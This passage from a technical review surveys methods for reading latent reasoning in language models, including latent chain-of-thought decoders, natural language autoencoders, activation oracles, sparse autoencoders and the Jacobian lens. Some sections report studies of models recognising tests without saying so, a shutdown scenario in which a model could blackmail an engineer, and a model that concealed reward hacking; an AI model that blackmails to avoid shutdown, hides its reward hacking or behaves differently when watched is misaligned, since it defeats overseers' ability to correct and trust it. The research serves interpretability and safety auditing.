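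*Latent Reward Steering* (2026) breaks down the hidden state at every token of a reasoning trace into simpler features, then scores it. Correct traces generally got higher scores than incorrect ones. According to the paper, this doesn't verify the final answer, because the scorer never extracts one. However, the scorer was trained only on labels for whether the final answer was correct, so a low score at one token doesn't establish that the error happened there.

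Scores for individual steps are easier to check when the model also writes the steps out. *TrajSelector* (2025) scores the hidden state at the end of each written step, so a person can read a low-scoring step and see whether it contains a mistake. With Coconut or CODI, they would have to decode each step's vector first.

### What a common benchmark would have to measure

A benchmark for latent steps needs tasks on which the steps matter, so it should compare each model with a version trained to answer directly. It should also accept every valid solution, so that it doesn't penalize models for combining two additions, as Coconut did with the crabs. Above all, it needs examples in which the steps are correct and the answer is wrong, or the reverse. Without these examples, a method that only predicts answers would do well.

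*When Shallow Wins* (March 2026) proposes a faithfulness score as a partial check on latent reasoning. The score has three components, which measure whether a model's internal states stay consistent between runs, whether the number of large changes across its layers matches the expected number of reasoning steps, and whether it uses a suitable amount of its depth for the problem. None of them checks the content of a step. A model that computes 35 twice in every run could score as well as one that computes 30 and 40.

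*Breaking the Chain* (2026) deals with content, though in models that state their intermediate results explicitly. Its datasets ask for an intermediate structure $\hat{m}$ and a decision $\hat{y}$, and a fixed rule $C$ determines which decision follows from the structure. The first measure is how often the two agree over $N$ problems:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{C(\hat{m}_i) = \hat{y}_i\}$$

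A model's decision can be consistent with its intermediate result without depending on it, so the paper also changes the intermediate result and checks whether the decision changes as the rule requires. A large gap between the two measures reveals that the model looks consistent but does not use its stated steps.

The same design could work for latent vectors if researchers can reliably change a vector's content. In Carmen's problem, they could replace the vectors that hold 30 and 40 with vectors from other problems that hold 20 and 50. The answer should still be 70, but both steps would be wrong. A method that grades steps should flag both, while one that only predicts the answer would have no basis for doing so. Replacing only one vector would test whether the method can locate a single error.

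The patching experiments on CODI suggest that this would be difficult but possible, since the model gave the intended new answer only some of the time. A benchmark would have to confirm that each replacement took effect, for instance by checking that replacing only the 30 with 20 changes the answer to 60. It would also have to work with looped models, where an intermediate result may have no fixed position.

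Changes to training could make latent steps easier to grade. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* trained latent positions directly on the steps they had replaced, and in later stages of training the model responded more strongly to counterfactual changes than it did without this supervision. A grader can also check each position against the step it was trained to represent, though the model has less freedom to find its own representations.

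## Training a translator from latent vectors to sentences

Forward chaining can turn decoded numbers into a sequence of steps, but only when the possible operations are few and known. Another option is to train a translator, a language model that takes a vector as input and writes a sentence or an equation.

### What a list of words leaves out

The output layer scores each word separately, so a list of top words loses the relations between them. If a vector represents the fact that Izzy has 5 fewer medals than Ali, the top words might be "Izzy", "Ali", "fewer" and "5", but the same list would fit Ali having 5 fewer than Izzy. Names and ideas that take several tokens are also hard to recover this way. For these, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) computes a direction for each candidate phrase, which someone has to supply, and compares it with the hidden state. It also tests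 whether the ranking changes when the same candidates are compared with other hidden states. A translator doesn't need candidates and can write any sentence, including a plausible one unrelated to the vector.

### Training the reasoner and the translator together

The losses of Coconut and CODI don't assign any content to a particular vector. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added a decoder that does. It has the same architecture as the reasoning model, receives only the latent vector $z_k$, and learns to write the $k$-th step of the gold trace, $s_k$. In Carmen's problem, for example, it would have to write "10 × 3 = 30" from one vector. The total loss is

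$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{step}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{answer}}, \qquad L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \log p(s_k \mid z_k)$$

where $p(s_k \mid z_k)$ is the probability the decoder gives to the correct step. This loss also changes the reasoning model, which learns to produce vectors that the decoder can read. The deployed model runs without the decoder and loses no speed, and a researcher can reattach the decoder to inspect the vectors.

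Wei and colleagues wanted to stop Coconut's training from collapsing. When they raised the number of latent steps to five, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The vectors had become almost identical, and projecting them produced numbers but hardly any plus or times signs. Adding the decoder kept training stable with up to eight latent steps.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) points out a drawback of this design, which is that the training signal for the steps no longer passes directly through the output layer that produces the answer. Its looped model, LOTUS, gives each step a block of several positions and trains the ordinary output layer to decode them, so projection can produce a whole equation.

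Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning, or SELR, uses one model for both jobs. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, have the model produce latent vectors and an answer, as Coconut does. In a separate pass, the same model receives those vectors with an instruction to decode them, but without the question, and writes out the steps. The loss adds the two tasks together:

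$$L = -\frac{1}{|a|} \log p(a \mid q, z) \;-\; \frac{1}{|s|} \log p(s \mid d, z)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $z$ the latent vectors, $a$ the answer, $d$ the decoding instruction and $s$ the written steps. Dividing by the length of each text stops long solutions from dominating. For arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to decode single steps from single vectors, then to decode the whole solution from six vectors.

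Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, reverse the order, so that the words come first and the vectors second. Their model reads the question in chunks of a few tokens. After each chunk, a small "thinking block" $T$ turns the hidden states $H_i$ into a short written thought $Z$, which is often empty. A compression block $C$ then turns the thought into vectors $S$, which the model adds to the next chunk $X$:

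$$Z_{i+1} = T(H_i), \qquad S_{i+1} = C(Z_{i+1}), \qquad \tilde{X}_{i+1} = X_{i+1} + S_{i+1}$$

The loss is the usual next-word loss plus a term for how well each $Z$ matches a gold thought. During training, the gold thoughts also replace the model's own, so all chunks can train in parallel. This requires matching each gold step to the earliest point in the question where it can be worked out. Amos and colleagues did this with a stronger language model or hand-written rules.

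The table shows accuracy on grade-school arithmetic. The latent baseline for SIM-CoT is the same model without the decoder, and for the other two methods it is Coconut.

| Method | Base model | Written steps | Latent baseline | With translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT on Coconut | GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6% | 44.8% |
| SIM-CoT on CODI | Llama, 1B | 58.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| SIM-CoT on CODI | Llama, 8B | 71.7% | 61.1% | 64.1% |
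| SELR | Llama, 1B | 64.1% | 30.8% | 42.5% |
| Thinking States | Qwen, 1.5B | 60.5% | 32.7% | 42.2% |

Learning to produce readable vectors improved accuracy in every row, but only GPT-2 did better than with written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute SELR's gap to its use of only six vectors, since their text model scored only 10.3% when they cut its reasoning off after six tokens. But that model never learned to reason in six tokens, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of cutting its reasoning short. They also left CODI out of their comparison because it provides no explanation of its vectors, although SIM-CoT had already added a decoder to CODI and reached 56.1% with a Llama model of the same size.

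Thinking States did better on other tasks. It matched written reasoning on questions that combine two facts (54.9% against 54.8% when the training data contained the facts). On a task that requires tracking a coin through a series of flips, models were trained on up to 40 flips and tested on 40 to 100. Thinking States scored 100% and written reasoning scored 64.4%.

### Do the translations match the reasoning?

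Higher accuracy shows that the extra training helps, but not that the model used the decoded steps. On that question, Wei and colleagues mainly offer a worked example for SIM-CoT, in which the decoder writes out the steps of a solution.

Zhao and colleagues tested SELR's explanations more thoroughly, using a version that answers questions about images. GPT-4o rated the similarity between the decoded reasoning and the reference reasoning at about 3.4 out of 5. Heima, an earlier latent model with a separately trained decoder for each of its three vectors, scored 3.2. These ratings measure whether the translator writes a good solution, which it could do even if the model it translates had reasoned badly.

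GPT-4o also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded text agreed with the model's own answer. For the best version, the average was 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should lead to that wrong answer, so the two averages should be similar. The gap is therefore evidence against the text reflecting real reasoning, although Zhao and colleagues take it as evidence for this. It is what one would expect from a translator that was trained only on correct solutions and therefore tends to write them.

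They give an example of this themselves. Tom sails from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The decoded steps for the return trip are all correct:

$$4 - 1 = 3, \qquad 3 \times 10 = 30, \qquad 30 / 6 = 5$$

But the model answered 2. It may have had the right results in its vectors and failed to use them, as Coconut did with Bailey's money. Or the translator, like a probe, may have done the arithmetic itself from the numbers 4, 1, 10 and 6. Hiding the question from the translator doesn't prevent this, because the vectors can carry the question's numbers.

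There is better reason to think that the explanations of Thinking States are part of the computation, because the model computes each state from the written thought alone. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, three quarters of the units are occupied, and the task is to find the number of unoccupied units on each floor. The model's thoughts were $15 \times 8 = 120$, $(3/4) \times 120 = 90$ and $120 - 90 = 30$, and it answered 30 instead of 2. A reader can see from these thoughts that the model solved the problem for the whole building. The words "on each floor" come at the end of the problem, after the model has produced most of its steps.

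Amos and colleagues tested this diagnosis by repeating the question at the start of every problem the model had got wrong. This fixed about one error in nine and raised overall accuracy from 42.2% to 48.7%, though accuracy could not have fallen because they left the correct answers unchanged.

Even here, the model may use information that the thoughts leave out, because it can still attend to the hidden states of earlier chunks. One could test how much the thoughts matter by editing them. If the model relies on them, changing 90 to 80 before the compression block runs should make the next thought $120 - 80 = 40$.

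### Translating the activations of an ordinary model

All three methods need written solutions for training, but Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) do not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and applied them to the company's existing Claude models that reason in text.

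An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer $V$ is a copy of the model under study. It receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a word's embedding and writes an explanation $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor $R$ is another copy, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It sees only the explanation and tries to recover $h$. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer:

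$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

For each hidden state, the version for open models samples several explanations and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns by ordinary regression. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

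Always guessing the average hidden state $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Without further training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first have another Claude model summarize the text before each hidden state, then train both parts on these summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which training with the reward then raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. They asked the summarizing model what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point, so the translator is first trained on another model's guesses about what such states contain.

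The explanations have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

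### Test recognition that the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognizes safety and capability tests without saying so. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. They picked 50 random positions from each response, translated the hidden states there, and had a language model grade the explanations. A response counted as test-aware if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test.

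Measured test recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never said that it was being tested. It said so in more than 5% of responses in only one evaluation, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The 5% threshold comes from a small control group of 50 ordinary coding sessions. The NLA flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% isn't clearly different from normal use. Small errors also add up because the method checks 50 explanations per response. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and these mistakes were independent, the method would flag about 5% of responses.

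The NLA measure can also miss real cases. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model mentioned it. Even explanations for positions right next to such a statement didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

In two further experiments, they changed either the prompt or the hidden states. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered measured recognition or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, but a translator that guessed from the text alone could also produce this result. The second experiment is more informative because it left the prompt unchanged. The researchers used a steering vector, a direction added to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour. They computed it by comparing a prompt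 that announces a test with one that doesn't. Adding this direction raised measured recognition in all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered recognition. The translator was evidently responding to the hidden states, although the experiment can't confirm what the model believed before steering.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question about a hidden state, such as whether it represents the current prompt as a test, whereas an NLA describes the state without being given a question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

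According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines three tasks: answering questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after the hidden states. The paper reports that current oracles are often vague or make things up, and proposes giving them hidden states from several layers and positions and training them on better conversations.

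The question itself can also mislead an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results. This removes any preference for the last option, but the question still suggests that the model has such a belief. An oracle may also fail to read particular concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies by changing only which model supplies the training activations.

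### Is the translator reading the vector or guessing?

A hidden state contains a lot of information about the nearby text, so a translator can recover that text and write what any reader would infer from it, without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion, the usual objection to these methods. If a translator recovers from the state that the problem involves 10 minutes and 3 crosswords, it can write "the model computes 30" even if the model computed 35.

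An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how hard this is to rule out. They trained oracles starting either from an NLA or from a model that had only learned to reproduce the preceding text. The oracles that started from the text-reproducing model often did about as well as the others, so many of the test questions may require little more than recovering the text.

Hidden states that don't come from any text offer a better control. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made them by adding and subtracting activations, as in the word analogy where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something close to "queen". The NLA explanations mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. Since the translator had no passage to recover, it must have been using the vector. However,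 this experiment tested single concepts rather than reasoning.

Researchers can also test whether a translator recovers facts that only the model was trained on. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that, on its definitions, secrets acquired in fine-tuning are the only case in which reading activations can beat reading the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* tested this case with twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The NLAs had learned only from the original models, so their weights didn't contain the secret, but they still produced the word at 14 to 27% of positions. However, a translator that recovers a hint about the night sky could guess "moon" without finding the secret itself. A fair comparison would give the same hints to a reader with no access to the activations.

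The equivalent test at Anthropic has a different weakness. Auditing agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited known flaws in its reward signal and concealed this. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12% of runs without access to the training data, while agents that could only talk to the model almost never did. But the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its explanations may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights rather than in the hidden states it was translating.

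*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks what a reader could learn from the text alone. One task is to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Qwen3-8B is asked for the language directly, in 32 different wordings, and is given either the essay or the NLA's explanations. If it can identify the language from the explanations but not from the essay, the explanations contain information that it couldn't get simply by reading the essay, though another model might.

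### Private codes and invented details

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code in which, for example, "rabbit" means "subtract". The reward wouldn't discourage this, and some early runs without the initial training on summaries produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

To test whether the explanations contained a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote them before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, although these changes would have destroyed a code that depended on exact wording or order. Removing contradictory claims lowered the FVE substantially. The researchers expected this because the rewrite removes information, but the drop also shows that passages that make little sense to a reader can help the reconstructor.

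An explanation can therefore identify a hidden state without describing it correctly, just as a catalogue number identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an independently developed method whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better than the explanations at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

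NLAs often get specific details wrong. The Decoder reports that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLAs' claims about the input text, about 64% of the claims about general topics were correct, but only 24% of those about specific details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable. Nobody can check claims about the model's thoughts against the text like this, and arithmetic depends on specific details.

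Editing an explanation can at least show whether it relates to the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and its NLA explanation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" throughout the explanation, converted the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the hidden state. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at a layer known to be involved in planning rhymes.

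SIM-CoT and SELR train their decoders to write ordinary reasoning steps, and neither has a reconstructor that could share a code with the decoder. Their main risk is that the decoder writes the correct solution even when the model did something else.

### Translators for models that reason in vectors

SIM-CoT, SELR and Heima all translate the latent vectors of models that reason mainly in latent space, but their translators learn from known solutions. The Claude experiments with NLAs used only ordinary models, and adapting the method to Coconut or CODI would raise new problems. NLA training starts with summaries of the text before each hidden state. All six of CODI's latent vectors follow the same text, so the translator would learn to write the same summary for each.

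An NLA writes about 500 tokens per hidden state, so translating the six vectors from a CODI problem takes about 3,000 tokens. That is slow but feasible for an audit, and less of a problem than translating a long transcript. Translating one state from each of Huginn's 32 loops would take about 16,000 tokens for a single word of output.

A good test would repeat the experiment that replaced the 16 in CODI's fifth vector with 18 on the team problem, using only cases in which the model's answer changed to match. A translator that reads the vector should then output 18, while one that solves the problem from the prompt's numbers would still output 16.

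## Discovering concepts in activations without naming them first

A linear probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. In the employee problem, a researcher could train probes to detect 180 and 240. But a model could instead add the two percentages to get 40% and then take the remaining 60% of 600. The probes would miss that route, and their failure wouldn't show what the model did instead.

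Discovery methods extract candidate concepts from the hidden states, and a person then works out what each candidate means. These methods would help most with problems that have no gold trace, provided the candidates correspond to something the model uses.

### Why one number rarely means one thing

*Beyond Dense States* (2026) notes that the individual numbers in Coconut's and CODI's hidden states have no clear meaning by themselves. A likely reason is that a model needs many more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions. It can fit them in by giving each concept a direction instead of a dimension and letting the directions overlap.

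Suppose a state has only two numbers but has to represent three features: "percentage", "subtraction" and "money". Their directions can point 120 degrees apart:

$$f_P = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_S = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_M = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A feature with strength 2 adds twice its direction to the state. A feature's score is the dot product of the state and the feature's direction.

| Active features (strength 2) | State | Percentage score | Subtraction score | Money score |
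|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Subtraction | (−1, 1.73) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Money | (−1, −1.73) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Percentage and subtraction | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first number in the state is −1 for both subtraction and money, so it can't be used to distinguish them, but the scores can. When one feature is active, only its own score is positive. When two are active, they interfere and both scores drop from 2 to 1, and three equally strong features cancel out. Overlapping directions therefore work only if few features are active at once. Interpretability researchers also call this arrangement superposition, but it is different from the superposition of several candidate next steps that people looked for in Coconut.

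### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions from a large collection of hidden states, without labels. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the state from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

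The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes one score per feature, the terms $b$ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives the loss as

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Gradient training can't use a count directly, so many versions penalize the sum of the feature strengths or keep only the few highest scores, a rule known as TopK.

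In the two-dimensional example, an encoder that used the three directions would turn $(-1, 1.73)$ into the strengths 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder would rebuild the state exactly. If percentage and subtraction were both active, the state would be $(1, 1.73)$ and the encoder would give the strengths 1, 1 and 0. The decoder would then return $(0.5, 0.87)$, half the original state.

The autoencoder's features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a label. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a feature labelled "numeric constraints and ranges" that responds to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1". The label is a hypothesis based on the strongest examples, and weaker activations may not fit it.

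### What can go wrong with the features

Reconstruction error matters even when it is low on average, because the missing part of a hidden state may contain the step someone wants to check. An intermediate result such as 60 may take up a small part of the state, and an autoencoder can lose it while reproducing everything else.

Different autoencoders can also learn different features. In the example, percentage and subtraction often occur together when a problem involves a discount. An autoencoder with a fourth feature could learn "discount" as a single direction pointing at $(1, 1.73)$. That state would then need one active feature instead of two, which lowers the penalty. Both lists of features describe the data. Which one an autoencoder learns depends on the size of the dictionary, the training examples and $\lambda$, so the list doesn't necessarily show which concepts the model uses.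 Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that autoencoder features may combine representations that should be separate.

A plain probe has an advantage wherever labels exist, because it is trained on exactly the distinction the researcher cares about. An autoencoder is worth the extra effort only if it turns up a candidate concept that nobody thought to label. Researchers then need to test that candidate as they would any decoded number, by checking whether changing the feature changes the answer as expected.

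### Autoencoders for reasoning

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* treats each decoder direction as a candidate for one reasoning behaviour. Researchers can also use these directions for steering. *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal COT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using text that was half mathematics and half ordinary chat. It then grouped about 4 million tokens by their active features. Differences between the groups may reflect notation and vocabulary as much as reasoning.

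*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) trained a dictionary of 256 features on activations from GPT-2 Medium, using only reasoning prompts to get features specific to reasoning. It kept 13 features active for each example and regularly reset features that had almost stopped responding. The "latent space" in the title refers to ordinary activations rather than vectors that a model feeds back to itself. The paper averaged the hidden states over each prompt, which discards the order of the steps. The dictionary also has fewer features than the hidden state has dimensions (1,024), so it can't recover a set of features that outnumbers the dimensions.

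*Beyond Dense States* builds sparse features into latent reasoning itself, so that each move from one latent state to the next passes through a small set of active features. It does this with transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict the output of a computation instead of rebuilding its input. The features are therefore part of the computation, which is an advantage over a dictionary trained afterwards. But sparsity alone doesn't give a feature a meaning that people can recognize, and the method requires a new model, so it doesn't help interpret an existing CODI model.

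Researchers could probably train an ordinary autoencoder on CODI's vectors. The 385,000 training problems of GSM8k-Aug would yield about 2.3 million vectors, six for each problem. Labelling the features would be harder, because all six vectors share the same surrounding text, which can't show how the third differs from the fifth.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic take their candidate concepts from the model's vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for directions that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Researchers don't have to choose the word in advance, but the lens can only find concepts that have a one-token name.

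A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the top-layer state changes when each number in an earlier state changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute it by running the model on 1,000 passages and tracing the effects backwards. They then average over the passages, over the positions $t$, and over all the positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(\text{top})}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_t}\right], \qquad \tilde{p}_t^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\, \text{N}(J^{(l)} h_t^{(l)})\big)$$

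The result is one matrix per layer. In a single passage, a direction may promote a word for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging across passages leaves the direction's general tendency to make the model say the word.

If $J^{(l)}$ leaves the state unchanged, the formula becomes ordinary vocabulary projection. The two methods agree in the last layers, but the J-lens produces readable output at earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that a tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, tends to skip the intermediate concept and show the answer. This is another reason to be cautious about the tuned-lens experiment on CODI, which reported final answers in the latent vectors.

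The vocabulary has more words than the hidden state has dimensions, so almost any state can be written as a mixture of enough word directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that can be written as a mixture of only a few word directions, usually at most 25, with no negative strengths. This sparsity also makes the two-dimensional example readable.

### Changing a spider into an ant

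Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions. If $V$ contains the two directions as columns, the edit is

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\,(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$$

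where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two strengths $c$ that best fit the state. Everything outside the two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate concept, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs, although the "spider" direction might also contain some of the answer 8.

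The lens can also show the steps of a calculation. When Opus 4.5 answered $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens showed 21, then 42, and finally 49 in later layers. In activation patching experiments, the same layers mattered for the calculation. The results appeared in order across layers, rather than across positions as in CODI's vectors, and the model wrote nothing before its answer.

### Arithmetic while copying a sentence

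In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers, the next piece of the word. The output contained only the sentence.

When the prompt mentioned the expression, its value appeared in the lens output on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on the expression added only slightly to this effect. Telling the model that the expression was irrelevant kept the value out more effectively than telling it not to think about the expression.

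A word in the lens doesn't always stand for a separate thought. After the model had read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When the model silently counted the 40 characters in a line, "forty" appeared alongside 39, 41 and 43. Someone who searched the top words for a known result would find it here, along with several wrong ones.

### How much the lens leaves unread

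The J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what an equal number of random directions would. After Gurnee and colleagues set aside features that simply produce the next word, at most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's features aligned with the J-space in any layer. Most of the features that did not align dealt with syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

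By these measures, the lens misses at least 90% of the variance and about 85% of the features. These figures don't measure how much of the computation it misses, because a small part of a hidden state can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by splitting representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapping each part separately. They used two tasks, one in which the model named something it had been asked to think of and one in which it answered questions like the one about the spider.

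| What they swapped | Naming task: new concept among top five words | Question task: answer changes as intended |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The researchers built a representation from labelled examples, much as one would build a probe. For the questions, the J-space part made up only 10–15% of that representation's variance but accounted for most of the effect. So a probe can identify a concept mainly from information that the model doesn't use to answer.

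Other computations bypass the J-space. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also broke lines at about the right column when no number appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers there had no effect. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic, but they can't predict which tasks will use it.

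The lens is particularly hard to use on arithmetic. Swapping one country for another changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and so on in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping number words at normal strength worked in none of 48. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may store them in directions that don't match the number tokens. The lens can sometimes read a calculation, as with the sequence 21, 42, 49, even though editing it is unreliable.

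In a safety test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens did reveal a concept that affected behaviour. It showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related concepts, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, and the model mentioned that it was in a test 3% of the time, down from 71%. Fewer such mentions may explain some of the increase in blackmail, since a model that never writes "this is a test" can't reason from that sentence.

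### Applying the lens to looped models

Gurnee and colleagues studied only ordinary models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) adapted the method to Huginn and Ouro-2.6B by treating each pass through a shared layer as a separate layer. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, so it has 192 layers by this count, and Huginn with 16 loops has 68.

A single lens aimed at the final output showed mostly punctuation for Ouro's first three loops. When Wang and Reid aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop onwards. They illustrate the difference with a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The concept "Italy" was present in the second and third loops, but the lens couldn't carry it from one to the other. In an ordinary model, a lens could carry the same concept across a comparable distance of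 39 layers.

Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which scores the output at the end of every loop. Each loop turns its results into a form close to words, and the next loop converts them back into its internal form. Plain vocabulary projection matched the model's final choice of word up to 92% of the time at the loop ends, where the training loss applies, but only 71% of the time one layer before the end of the last loop.

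Huginn's training scores only the final output. The lenses Wang and Reid used on it worked across about two loops, wherever they were aimed, but the content itself lasted through all 16. A lens fitted for one loop also worked for the others. These results improve on those in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, where two simpler lenses gave contradictory readings of the same states. Weaker evidence comes from BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project that found vocabulary projection could sometimes show Huginn refining its answer.

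To edit a concept in Ouro, researchers have to repeat the edit in every remaining loop, because each loop tends to restore the original content. Huginn could put its own computed concepts into words 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never reported a concept that Wang and Reid had inserted. Ouro could report inserted concepts. Wang and Reid link this difference to Ouro's training, which scores every loop, but the two models also differ in size, number of loops and the layers they repeat, so training may not be the only cause.

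An edit can also fail because the test is weak. In one experiment, Wang and Reid found no effect when they removed a single direction, but they found an effect when they removed ten.

### Do latent vectors stay close to words?

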